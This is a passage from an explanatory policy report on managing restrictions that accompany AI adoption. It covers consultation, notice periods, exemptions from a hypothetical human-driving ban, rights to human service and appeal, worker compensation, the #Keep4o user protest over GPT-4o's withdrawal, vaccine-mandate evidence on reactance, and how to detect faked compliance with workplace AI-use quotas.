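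Thacher argues that tactics for winning compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as a test of whether they work. A 1990 experiment by the psychologist Allan Lind and his colleagues shows why. Students who were given a work target thought it fairer if they could comment before the experimenter set it. Those who could comment only afterwards, when nothing they said could change the target, still thought it fairer than students who had no say. An unscrupulous council could exploit this by holding friendly public meetings about a ban it had already decided on.

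### When to consult, and how much notice to give

Such a council would fail a test that English courts apply to consultations. A public body that consults people must do so while its proposal is still at a formative stage, give them enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously take their answers into account. If it doesn't, a court can quash the decision. For the example city, this means asking about a closure before choosing the streets, hours and exemptions. The plumber whose tools won't fit in a driverless car can help most at this stage, when the plan is still easy to change.

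Consultation takes months, and the people who respond are rarely typical. The 50,000 enthusiasts in the example city would probably fill in more forms than the 600,000 reluctant commuters. The planner could also question a random sample of residents, and seek out people the sample would mostly miss, such as wheelchair users, night workers and taxi drivers who live outside the city. Afterwards the council should publish what it changed and why it rejected other suggestions. If it changed nothing, residents can then judge whether it had good reasons or wasn't listening.

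Employers can face similar duties. German firms that plan to use AI in work processes must inform the works council, which staff elect. The council can bring in an expert at the firm's expense to assess the system. This process slows the firm down, but it may reveal, for example, that a tool meant to save time on routine letters makes the difficult ones take longer.

Notice gives people time to sell a car or learn another trade, but it also delays any benefits of the rule. The harm from that delay depends on what the rule covers. If AI has the lower death rate of 0.3 per 100 million miles, giving eighteen months' notice of a ban in the example city's centre would lead to one or two deaths that an immediate ban would have prevented. For a citywide ban, the number would be about 68, but people would also need more time to prepare.

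The legal minimum notice for workers is much shorter. US federal law generally requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. New York State requires 90 days and includes somewhat smaller employers. Since 2025, New York has also asked employers on its notice form whether automation contributed to the layoff. Ninety days gives workers time to start looking for work, but rarely enough to train for a new occupation.

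### Who should be exempt

Some exemptions follow from the argument for a ban. Bhargava and Berkey's argument applies only to people who have a comparable substitute, and they count inconvenience as a drawback. A man who can drive only his own adapted van has no such substitute until a driverless car can take his wheelchair, so exempting him is consistent with the argument and not a special favour.

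Disability exemptions are already common. London's congestion charge does not apply to disabled people who hold a Blue Badge parking permit and register it. Such exemptions lead to some fraud, and to checks that burden the people they are supposed to help. A city could reduce that burden by accepting an existing permit instead of creating a new test. It should also keep the exemption until accessible driverless cars reach the people who need them, even if that takes longer than it had hoped.

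Rural exemptions have a similar justification. Kansas lets 14-year-olds who live or work on a farm drive to their work and to school, since nobody else may be free to take them. But rural roads in the United States have roughly one and a half times as many deaths per mile driven as urban roads, so a national ban that exempted them would leave out many of the miles where a safe substitute could do the most good. A citywide ban is easier, because people from the countryside can still drive to the city's edge and continue by bus or driverless car.

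Hobby driving is the hardest case because enthusiasts don't want the substitute. Hancock (2020), in *Driving Into the Future*, expects human driving to survive only in a few places where enthusiasts keep it going, as they do with steam trains. An article in The Conversation compares driving to smoking, which many people enjoy but the law bans in public places, and suggests setting aside safe spaces for driving. London already exempts most vehicles over 40 years old from its charge on polluting vehicles, even though they are often among the dirtiest. This is presumably because there are few of them and their owners don't drive them much.

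Müller and Gogoll, in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, hoped to reconcile driving enthusiasts to a ban. Their ban covers regular traffic, which leaves room for driving in other conditions. Any such compromise should meet the standard they set for ordinary traffic, that the people put at risk get some compensation. A closed racetrack easily passes because everyone there has chosen the risk. A mountain road reserved for enthusiasts on Sunday mornings is more doubtful, because the people who live beside it may get nothing in return.

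Another compromise would let people steer on public roads, not just racetracks, while software stopped them from doing anything dangerous. If it worked well enough, the risk to others could be close to that of a driverless car. Toyota has worked on such a system. But if the software intervened often enough to match a driverless car's safety record, enthusiasts might no longer feel that they were driving, and if it intervened less, it would save fewer lives. Engineers would have to measure both how safe the car was and whether enthusiasts still enjoyed driving it.

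Three in four Americans in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted to always be able to take control in an emergency, so planners need to decide whether to allow it. Müller and Gogoll left this question open because their argument did not depend on it. An emergency control would leave most of the restriction in place, but people might use it to override the software when the software was right.

### Keeping a person available

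A human alternative lets people have a task done by a person, or do it themselves, after AI has become the normal way to do it. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Constitutional Court, treats this choice as a matter of drivers' rights. "People should be able to decide whether to surrender the steering wheel or not," he said in an interview with Volkswagen, according to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020). This was one lawyer's opinion, given to a carmaker, and no court has ruled on a ban on human driving.

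Legislators have begun to write such a right into law for services. Voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to "an offline life" to their constitution in 2023, with 94% in favour. A Spanish law of December 2025 requires large companies to let customers speak to a person when they ask, sets a target of about three minutes for answering calls, and gives firms a year to adapt. Since June 2026, EU law has required companies that sell financial services online through chatbots or similar tools to provide a person on request before the customer signs a contract.

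These laws help people who can't use the automated service and people whose problem it doesn't recognise. They also give everyone else an alternative when the system fails. But a human service costs more per person as fewer people use it. A city counter that costs $500,000 a year costs $5 a visit at 100,000 visits a year, but $100 a visit at 5,000. Officials will then be tempted to shorten its hours, which drives away more people and makes the counter look even less worthwhile. A legal limit on waiting times, like Spain's, makes it harder to cut the hours without anyone noticing.

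None of these laws would let someone insist on a human taxi driver. A right to reach a person is different from a right to have a person do the whole task, so a Spanish phone company can still send every caller to a chatbot first.

### Appealing to a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The usual example is an online lender refusing a loan without any human involvement. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A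 law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

If software in an EU city rejected the plumber's application for an exemption from the driving ban, Article 22 would probably apply, because the refusal affects his livelihood. It would not apply to the ban itself, which is a general rule made by people, or to a chatbot that told him the wrong time for a bus. An official might also approve whatever the software recommends, so that a person makes the decision only formally. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

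Newer laws differ on how much human involvement people should get. Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 in 2025 to allow fully automated decisions in more cases, as long as people can contest them and ask for a person to intervene. California adopted rules the same year that will, from 2027, let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to someone with the power to overturn the result. The EU is stricter about decisions affecting people who work through apps such as Uber. Its member states had until 2 December 2026 to ensure that only a human can suspend or close a worker's account.

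An appeals process costs less than a human alternative because staff review only the disputed cases. If software handled 20,000 applications for exemptions and 5% of people appealed, the city would review 1,000. But an appeal comes after the harm, and the people who most need help may be the least likely to ask for it. The person hearing the appeal also needs the time and authority to change the decision.

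Involving a human can make people trust an AI system more without making the system better. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large German savings bank whose customers were deciding how to invest in personal loans. Some customers received advice from an AI, and others received advice from a banker who used the AI but had the final say. The bankers changed the kind of advice given without reducing its average quality. Customers followed the bankers' advice more closely, especially for risky investments, and earned more as a result.

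In a further online experiment, the researchers found no sign that people expected the combined advice to be better. They seem to have felt more comfortable because a person was involved. This was good for the bank's customers, since the advice was worth following. But the same comfort could lead people to accept a bad system, and Yang and colleagues note that the effect could work "for better or worse". A city that has a friendly official present its exemption software's decisions should therefore publish how often she overturns them, and how often an independent check finds that she should have overturned them.

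### Paying for lost work

A ban on human driving could save lives across a city while taking the income of a few thousand people who drive for a living. Compensating them spreads that loss among the people who benefit from the ban. It may also reduce opposition, including from drivers' unions, but it would be fair even if it did not.

The closest precedents come from the arrival of Uber. The Australian state of Victoria removed its limit on taxi licences in 2017, which made existing licences almost worthless. It paid owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more, and put a A$1 levy on taxi and ride-hailing trips. Some owners had paid as much as A$500,000 for a licence, so they remained angry. Drivers who had rented a licence got no comparable payment, although many had less money than the owners. It is much easier to compensate people for a licence with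 a known price than for a job they expected to keep.

A similar levy could work for driverless cars. If 5,000 drivers in the example city lost their work, paying each of them $40,000 would cost $200 million. A charge of one cent a mile on the city's 5 billion miles a year would raise that in four years and add ten cents to a ten-mile trip. The planner would still have to decide whether someone who drove for Uber on Saturday nights should get as much as someone who had driven a cab for thirty years. Paying by recent earnings is simple, but it gives least to people who were recently ill or caring for a child.

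### The protest over GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' option to use its predecessor, GPT-4o. Many users objected on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option, at first for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and sorted them all by theme. About 13% concerned dependence on the model for work or other tasks, and 27% expressed attachment to it, sometimes as a friend. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

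Lai then used lists of phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and to identify posts that mentioned rights or the relationship with the model.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Language of rights | Language of attachment or grief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicitly | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| As coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

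Posts that complained of coercion were more than three times as likely as the others to mention rights, but no more likely to express grief. This fits reactance theory, though Lai calls the pattern suggestive because the top group has only 31 posts.

The study has other limitations. The 51.6% amounts to 16 posts, and the collection came from only 381 accounts, so a few prolific people could have produced much of the pattern. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on her is already close to making a claim about rights, so the two measures may partly capture the same complaint. Lai also formed the hypothesis while reading the posts and then tested it on the same posts. People who were content with GPT-5, or who stopped using ChatGPT, had little reason to use the hashtag.

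The study is more useful for explaining why people protested instead of leaving. Lai uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", or going elsewhere, and "voice", or trying to change things from within. Few of the posts described moving to another company's AI. Many users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they could not take it elsewhere and could only complain to OpenAI. Residents under a citywide driving ban would also find exit hard, since they would have to move house or give up driving.

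However, these users lost one AI system and received another, so their protest is weak evidence of how people would react to losing a human option. They faced no ban, and they could still write their own emails or talk to a friend. Losing a human option can also take away skills, jobs and a way of checking the machine's work. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o in days because it still had the model. A city that had let its taxi drivers retrain and its garages close could not restore human driving as quickly.

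A temporary alternative may be withdrawn while some people still depend on it. In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT after all, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people. Low use is a reason to ask whether an alternative is worth its cost, but it doesn't measure how much the remaining users depend on it. A city should say in advance how it will decide when to close its last human counter, and should consult the people who still use it.

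### Whether exemptions weaken a rule

Exemptions could backfire. Laurin's theory implies that people accept a complete restriction more readily than one with exemptions. A banned driver who sees her exempt neighbour still driving may resent the rule more, campaign for her own exemption, or conclude that the council will give way if enough people complain.

California's experience with school vaccination partly supports this worry. Until 2016, parents could refuse required vaccines because of personal beliefs. After the state ended that exemption, the share of kindergarten children with a medical exemption rose from about 0.2% to 0.7% within two years, and some of those children presumably had no medical reason. But the share with all required vaccines also rose, from about 93% to 95%. Some parents switched to the medical exemption, but most of the gain in vaccination remained, so keeping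 that exemption did not make the rule ineffective.

The certainty experiments varied whether a rule would take effect and did not test exemptions, so they don't settle the question. A narrow exemption can still be certain. If the rule is "Wheelchair users may drive until accessible cars are available", everyone else knows they must stop. Everyone has a reason to apply if the rule is "The council will consider special circumstances". That version is also less fair, because people with time and confidence will make the best applications.

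The planner can estimate how much an exemption needs to achieve. Suppose a citywide ban would save 45 lives a year and has a 60% chance of lasting, so it saves 27 a year on average. If exemptions covered 10% of the miles and those drivers were about as safe as others, the ban would save 40 or 41 lives a year while it lasted. The exemptions would save more lives than they lost if they raised the ban's chance of lasting above about 67%. Exempting people who have no substitute might well do that, since news stories about them would damage support for the ban the most. They should have the exemption even if it doesn't, because the argument for the ban does not apply to them. A broad hobby exemption lacks that justification, so the case for it depends much more on whether it would keep the ban in place.

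To find out, researchers could show residents one of four versions of a ban, with or without clear exemptions, and either settled or still awaiting a vote. They would need to analyse people who qualify for an exemption separately from people who don't, since an exemption might please the first group and anger the second. Besides asking about fairness and anger, they could give participants a real chance to sign a petition. If clear exemptions made people who don't qualify angrier even when the ban was settled, the worry about incomplete rules would have good support. A fifth version with vague exemptions would show whether the problem is having exemptions at all or not knowing who can get one.

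## Checking compliance and its side effects

If the example city bans human driving, cameras can show whether drivers obey by counting how many people still drive. The planner also needs to know what else the ban changes. Drivers might obey only because of the cameras, and lose interest in driverless cars that they would once have chosen freely. When enforcement makes people less willing to do something of their own accord, the effect is called crowding out. The ban could also cause spillover, such as angry drivers speeding in the suburbs.

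Covid vaccination is the best-studied recent mandate. In 2021 many governments and employers required it for work, travel or entry to places like restaurants, and researchers looked for both side effects.

### Evidence that compulsion can backfire

*Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2021) reports on two surveys of the same 2,653 Germans, taken in the spring and autumn of 2020, before any vaccine was available. The surveys asked how far people would agree to have the vaccine if the government recommended it, and if the government made it compulsory and checked compliance. The share who fully agreed to compulsory vaccination fell from 44% to 28%, even though daily infections had risen about 15-fold. Support for voluntary vaccination barely changed, at about two-thirds, which suggests that people had turned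 against the compulsion rather than the vaccine.

Reactance is one possible reason. Compulsion may also stop people from seeing vaccination as a moral choice, or suggest that officials don't trust them to do the right thing. The survey gives some support to the moral choice explanation, because people who said they were willing to help others were more likely to support voluntary vaccination but not compulsory vaccination. Similarly, a driver who would leave her car at home to protect cyclists might take less pride in doing so if the law required it.

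Compulsion could also weaken the influence people have on each other. Schmelz and Bowles modelled a population in which people become more willing to be vaccinated as they see others vaccinated, but this effect is weaker under a mandate because those others may have had no choice. As an invented example, suppose 30% of people would want a voluntary vaccine before anyone had received it, and every further 10% of the population vaccinated would win over another 6%. Vaccination would spread until 75% of people had chosen it. Now suppose a mandate lowers the initial 30% to 25% and the 6% gain to 4%. Even if the mandate got everyone vaccinated, only 65% would be willing, compared with 75% without it.

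The German opposition proved partly temporary. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports a third survey, which 2,018 people answered in May 2021. Opposition to compulsory vaccination had risen from 29% to 43% during 2020 but had since fallen to 32%. Only 3.3% of people had opposed voluntary vaccination in all three surveys, while 16.5% had opposed compulsory vaccination in all three. Three-quarters of that 16.5% had been willing to have the vaccine voluntarily at least once, so an early mandate might have hardened opposition that would otherwise have faded. By late July, when 73% of adults had received a dose, a mandate would have changed the attitudes of the rest very little.

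There is also evidence that making one measure compulsory can reduce people's willingness to follow others. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, asked 993 Germans to imagine that Covid vaccination was either compulsory or voluntary. Average reactance, or anger at the policy, was 3.44 out of 7 when vaccination was compulsory and 2.54 when it was voluntary, and angrier people were less inclined to have a voluntary flu vaccine. Among people who already disliked mandates, the anger caused by compulsion was associated with a drop of 0.85 points, on a seven-point scale, in their intention to have the flu vaccine. People who favoured mandates were angrier when vaccination was voluntary, so for them compulsion was associated with a small gain. In a second experiment, with 579 Americans, angrier people also planned to wear masks and keep their distance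 slightly less often.

Sprengholz, Betsch and Böhm (2021), in *Reactance revisited*, compared reactions to a Covid vaccine mandate and a Covid vaccine shortage. Among 1,394 Americans, those angered by the mandate were less inclined to have an unrelated chickenpox vaccine, while those angered by the shortage were more inclined to have it. This fits reactance theory well, because each group moved towards the option it felt it was losing. But the researchers described the effects on chickenpox vaccination and protective behaviour as "rather small".

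These experiments probably overstate the spillover. The researchers could randomly assign people to a policy but not to a level of anger about it. Someone who distrusts all vaccines is likely to resent a Covid mandate and also to skip the flu vaccine, whether or not the resentment affects that decision.

### Evidence that it usually does not

Albarracin, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from four American studies. In the largest, 606 adults imagined that their employer either required vaccination against a new disease or left the decision to them. Average intention to have the vaccine was 3.59 out of 5 with the requirement and 3.36 without it. Two experiments with about 360 people each found similarly small gains of 0.18 and 0.15. In the fourth study,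 86% of 299 people said they would have a Covid vaccine if work, travel or school required it, while 68% said they would want a free one that day. That gap is hard to interpret because the two questions differ in more than compulsion.

The German and American studies asked different questions, so their results are easier to reconcile than they look. Schmelz and Bowles deliberately asked whether people agreed with being vaccinated rather than whether they would obey a mandate. Albarracin and colleagues asked how likely people were to get the vaccine. An employee could object strongly to a requirement and still expect to get vaccinated.

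Records of actual vaccinations also suggest that compulsion usually works. Fayaz-Farkhad and Jung (2023), in *Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, reviewed research on mandates, payments and vaccine passes, which people had to show to enter places such as restaurants and gyms. One study estimated how passes changed the number of daily doses in six countries:

| Country | Change in daily doses | Clear effect? |
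|---|---|---|
| France | +41% | Yes |
| Switzerland | +27% | Yes |
| Israel | +25% | Yes |
| Italy | +14% | Yes |
| Denmark | +11% | No |
| Germany | +11% | No |

Germany had already vaccinated a fairly large share of its population when it introduced its pass, while Denmark introduced its pass when vaccine was scarce. Passes generally raised vaccination more where more people were unvaccinated. They also had a larger effect on younger people, probably because older people go to fewer nightclubs. In Canada, first doses rose by about 66%, with larger gains where the pass took effect soon after the announcement.

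The review lists nine results on mandates and labels two of them negative. One of the two concerns how much people would avoid a future Covid vaccine, so its fall of 13.7% seems to mean that they would avoid it less. That leaves one negative result, from a German experiment in which making Covid vaccination compulsory for children reduced intentions to vaccinate against chickenpox. In another entry, a mandate raised Americans' intentions to have a chickenpox vaccine by 9.4%. This result appears to come from *Reactance revisited*, in which case the mandate did anger some participants, but others outweighed them in the overall result.

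Only one of the nine results on mandates concerns actual vaccinations, but later studies provide more evidence on them. Among US health workers, state mandates were associated with a rise in vaccination of 2.9 to 6.0 percentage points, from a baseline of 84% to 88%. Most of the rise came in the first four weeks, according to *State COVID-19 Vaccine Mandates and Uptake Among Health Care Workers*. Stricter rules seem to have raised vaccination more. *Assessing the impact of COVID-19 passes and mandates on disease transmission* describes a study of nursing homes in which vaccination rose by 5.4 points where staff had no alternative and by 2.2 points where they could take tests instead.

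Some of these gains may have come from people leaving their jobs. Abouk, Earle and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting Public Health with Blunt Instruments*, found that the probability of working in health care fell by 6% after a state introduced a mandate. Suppose a hospital has 100 staff, 85 of them vaccinated, and six of the unvaccinated resign. The vaccination rate rises from 85% to about 90%, even though nobody else has been vaccinated. Some of the people who left in these states had presumably been vaccinated, so departures can't explain the whole gain, but a planner who looked only at the vaccination rate would miss them.

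City mandates had less effect. A study of nine US cities that required vaccination for indoor venues found no consistent rise in first doses, according to Pharmacy Times' *US Vaccine Mandates During COVID-19 Did Not Raise Vaccination Rates*. The rules came late, when most willing people had already been vaccinated. Mercatus Center's *Indoor Vaccine Mandates in US Cities, Vaccination Behavior, and COVID-19 Outcomes* points out that people could also avoid a city's rule by going to a neighboring city. Drivers could do the same if only one district banned human driving.

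Overall, vaccine mandates seem more likely to achieve little than to backfire. This is only moderately good news for a city planning a driving ban, which has to overcome people's reluctance every day. A vaccine mandate has to do so only once or twice per person, because vaccination takes a few minutes and can't be undone.

### How compliance can hide falling legitimacy

Surveys are a poor guide to whether people will comply with a mandate. Respondents can say they would refuse just to express annoyance, without facing any consequences, but an employee who actually refuses may lose her job. Convenience matters too, since someone who meant to skip her flu vaccine may accept it when a nurse offers. Sprengholz and his co-authors thought reactance would be stronger in real life, when people lost a freedom. People may indeed be angrier then, but there is little sign of stronger reactance in the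 vaccination figures.

The gap between what people feel and what they do is useful information. In the largest study by Albarracin and colleagues, the requirement affected people's sense of obligation differently from their intentions. The table gives the estimates, on five-point scales, for people well above and well below average in trait reactance.

| | Vaccination required | Left to the employee |
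|---|---|---|
| Intention, more reactant people | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Intention, less reactant people | 3.70 | 3.45 |
| Felt obligation, more reactant people | 2.98 | 3.29 |
| Felt obligation, less reactant people | 3.58 | 3.53 |

People who were more reactant felt less obliged to have the vaccine when their employer required it, but they were, if anything, more inclined to have it. An employer who checked only vaccination records would have considered the requirement a success and missed the weaker sense of obligation.

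This result needs to be replicated. Felt obligation was one of four attitudes the researchers tested, and they measured it by asking whether getting the vaccine was moral and law-abiding. They did not ask whether the employer had a right to make the rule, so felt obligation is only a rough measure of perceived legitimacy here. An average intention of 3.48 also means that many people in the group were unsure.

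Other evidence makes the pattern plausible, though. In a South African survey, *Correlates of COVID-19 vaccination intentions and opinions about mandates*, only about a fifth of the people who said they would get the vaccine "if required" supported requiring it. In the interviews for *It's not that I don't trust vaccines*, some people said they had followed curfews and travel bans whatever they thought of the authorities.

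Compliance without a sense of obligation depends on enforcement. Suppose that, without cameras, 95% of drivers who feel obliged to obey the ban would obey it, compared with 40% of other drivers. If 60% of drivers feel obliged, 73% would obey during a camera failure. If that share falls to 45%, about 65% would. With the cameras working, compliance might be 97% in both cases, so the city would not notice the decline in felt obligation until the cameras broke or a candidate for mayor promised repeal.

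### Effects on later vaccines and on trust

Since 2023, researchers have studied whether Covid mandates did lasting harm, and the answer is still unclear. Rains and Richards compared US states that had mandates with states that banned vaccine requirements. The states with mandates had lower uptake of Covid boosters and flu vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine mandates may have had unintended consequences, researchers say*.

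However, their comparison adjusted for each state's Covid vaccination rate, which a mandate could have changed. If two states both vaccinated 70% of people, but one needed a mandate to do it, that state's residents were probably more hesitant to begin with and would have had fewer boosters anyway. Fitzgerald (2024), in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, take-up*, reran the analysis without this adjustment and found that states with mandates had higher uptake of boosters and flu vaccines. He does not conclude that mandates caused the higher uptake, because the two groups of states differ in many other ways.

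Researchers can also look for reactance by studying what happens when a threat goes away. In *How Partisan Policies Can Shape Health Behaviors*, Brosi, Tung and colleagues (2026) studied US states that banned organisations from demanding proof of vaccination. Where governors did this by executive order, weekly first doses over the next eight weeks rose by 38% to 44% more than in nearby counties across the state border. The increase was concentrated in counties with more Trump voters and more vaccine hesitancy, which fits the idea that people accepted the vaccine once they felt free to refuse it. But the study found no significant effect for all the bans combined, or for those passed by legislatures. Several governors also acted in spring 2021, just as states were opening vaccination to all adults, so the timing may explain part of the result.

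Individual accounts suggest that some people carried their resentment of the Covid mandates over to other vaccinations. *A Psychosocial Critique of the Consequences of the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports more resistance to flu vaccination in interviews with British care-home staff about the mandates, though interviews can't show how common this was. In *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness*, about a quarter of the people unwilling to have a booster mentioned mistrust of the vaccine, even though they had already had at least one dose. Some may have felt forced into the first dose, but the study doesn't establish that.

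Losing trust seems to matter. *The association between populist-aligned views and engagement with public health interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 80,906 French adults. Among those undecided about the vaccine, people who kept trusting the government had 71% higher odds of getting vaccinated than people who had never trusted it, while people who lost their trust had 18% lower odds. This is a reason for planners to track trust, but it doesn't show that mandates reduce it.

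Spillover can also happen through politics. CIDRAP's *COVID fueled surge in state vaccine legislation, research suggests* reports that US state legislators introduced many more vaccine bills after the pandemic, and that nearly one in ten of the antivaccine bills in one study became law. The surge had several causes, including some voters' belief in medical freedom. Laws that weaken school vaccination also affect children whose parents took no part in the backlash.

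### The German measles mandate

Researchers predicted a spillover from Germany's measles rule and could then compare the prediction with official figures, which is rarely possible. Since March 2020, children there have needed proof of measles immunity to attend nursery or school, while other vaccines have remained voluntary. Parents who resented the rule might therefore have skipped the other vaccines.

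Neufeind, Schmid-Küpke and colleagues (2022), in *How a generally well-accepted measles vaccine mandate may lead to inequities*, surveyed 4,863 parents six months after the mandate began. About 74% supported it for children at nursery and school, and 14% were clearly reactant. Each extra point of reactance on a five-point scale was associated with about half the odds that a baby had received the standard six-in-one vaccine, or 27% lower odds after the researchers accounted for other attitudes, such as confidence in vaccines. They warned that the mandate might reduce uptake of other vaccines.

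The first official data, for 2020, showed no such fall in infants' uptake of the diphtheria and meningococcal C vaccines. Neufeind and colleagues suggest that some parents may have accepted other vaccines while at the doctor's for the measles one, which could have offset refusals by angry parents. The angry parents may also have been people who would have refused the other vaccines anyway. One year of data isn't enough to tell, especially as families with children already at nursery or school eventually had until July 2022 to provide proof.

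The survey also found that parents with less education or income knew less about the mandate. Some families who break a rule may not have heard of it, and a planner who assumed they were all defying it deliberately would fine people who only needed to be told about it.

### Required AI use at work

After Shopify, other companies began to require AI use in 2025. In June a Microsoft executive told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". In August the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said he had fired engineers who had no good excuse for not signing up for AI coding tools within days.

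*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of such a policy, and it is independent of any AI vendor. It followed a large medical-device company in China that gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff access to an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 15% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned people the first time they missed the target and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

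By the end of June, 59% of staff had tried the assistant at least once. The mandate probably caused most of this increase, but the other 41% had never used the assistant even though they were required to. Much of the use was fake or pointless. About 31% of queries repeated an earlier one word for word or had nothing to do with work. Among people who used the tool in a given month, 12% stopped at exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. Use more than doubled in the last working days of the month as people rushed to reach the target.

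In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters halved it to 100. Some branches took the memo announcing the change as an order and others as a suggestion, so they switched at different times, and 15 did not switch that year. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare the branches. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per person a month, of which 26 were repeated or off-task. Useful queries barely changed. Sales per person rose by 7%, perhaps because staff had more time to sell, but the researchers had sales figures from only eight branches.

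This is strong evidence that a high quota can waste time without increasing useful work. It does not show that the company should have had no mandate, since it still required 100 queries. The faking also does not prove that staff were angry, because someone who likes the assistant but has only 120 real questions a month would still need to invent 80 more. Drivers cheated the seat-belt buzzer similarly, and some Chinese students required to log runs on an app have paid others to run for them, according to *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps*. Faking is harder when the tool does the task itself, as it did in Cao's experiment with sales workers.

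People may also hide AI use. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes a field experiment with workers on an online labour marketplace who were competing for longer contracts. They relied on AI less when a human-resources evaluator could see them doing so, because they feared it would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement. As a result, they missed about a quarter of the cases in which working with AI could have succeeded. Monitoring can therefore raise or lower the figures, depending on what workers think their employer wants to see.

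Surveys of resistance produce more dramatic results but are less reliable. The most widely quoted figure is that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admit to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. It comes from a survey of 2,400 people, half of them executives, by the research firm Workplace Intelligence and Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that "sabotage" included refusing to use AI and deliberately producing poor work, but also using unapproved AI tools. An employee who likes AI enough to pay for her own chatbot could therefore count as a saboteur, so the figure doesn't measure how many employees are trying to make AI fail.

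The same survey suggests why people might hide their objections. Of the executives, 60% were considering cutting employees who refused to adopt AI, and 77% said people who would not become proficient would miss out on promotion. If those threats are credible, high use is weak evidence of what staff think of the tools.

Software Finder, also a commercial firm, asked more directly about faking in a June 2026 survey of 1,005 American workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, reports that 13% admitted pretending to use AI while doing the work by hand, and half said they were actively resisting new AI tools. Some of this resistance may be reasonable. About 45% of workers said they held back partly for fear of becoming replaceable, and only 16% believed their company was adopting AI for its real business value. An employer should find out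 whether these concerns are justified before trying to change workers' minds.

### What to monitor

Planners should start measuring before the rule takes effect and also measure a similar place without such a rule, as in a trial. They need to track at least five things.

Checks on use should measure whether an AI system contributes to the work, not just whether people run it. A hospital might require radiologists to run every scan through an AI system. If they open the results and ignore them, the hospital's records will show that AI checked every scan, even though it influenced none of the diagnoses. The hospital would do better to measure how often radiologists changed their conclusions after seeing the results, and whether those changes were correct. It should also count the people who leave, since their departure can make the remaining staff look more compliant.

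**Evasion** includes driving with a false number plate, using someone else's exemption or taking a trip to the next city. People may not admit to this even in an anonymous survey. One solution is to give half the sample a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I have used someone else's exemption." Both halves are asked only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to confess. If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.0, about 10% of people have probably used someone else's exemption. But with 1,000 people in each half, the estimate could easily be wrong by nine percentage points either way, so the method is better for detecting widespread evasion than small changes.

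**Faked use** often leaves a pattern in the records, such as totals just above a quota, repeated entries or a rush before a deadline. An employer can look for these patterns without reading everyone's queries, which would be intrusive and might provoke more resentment than the mandate itself. If the employer needs to judge what the queries contain, an outside researcher could check an anonymous sample.

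**Felt obligation** has to be measured with a survey, because cameras and usage logs can't detect it. The city could ask people whether they think the council has the right to make the rule, and whether they would obey it if they knew nobody was checking. The results are most useful when the same people answer each time, as in the German panel. Someone other than the council or the employer should collect the answers, particularly if people could lose their jobs for refusing.

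**Related behaviour** is behaviour that the rule doesn't cover but resentment might affect. For a driving ban, this includes speeding outside the zone, unpaid parking fines and voluntary use of driverless cars elsewhere. For an AI mandate, it might include volunteering for other projects or reporting mistakes. The planner should choose a few behaviours in advance, because anyone who checks fifty will probably find one that got worse by chance.

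| Reading | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| High use and steady felt obligation | People accept the rule | See whether use holds up with lighter enforcement |
| High use but falling felt obligation | People obey because of enforcement | Ask what they object to, and fix what is fixable |
| Use just above the quota, with many repeated entries | People are faking use to meet the target | Lower the quota or measure results instead |
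| Low use but steady felt obligation | People have not heard of the rule or can't follow it | Explain it and remove practical obstacles before fining anyone |
| Low use and low felt obligation | People are refusing | Reconsider the rule as well as its enforcement |
| Rising use while staff or visitors leave | The people who object are going elsewhere | Count them and ask why they left |
| Related behaviour worsens more than in the comparison area | Spillover | Include the harm when judging the rule |

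## Judging whether the restriction speeds the transition

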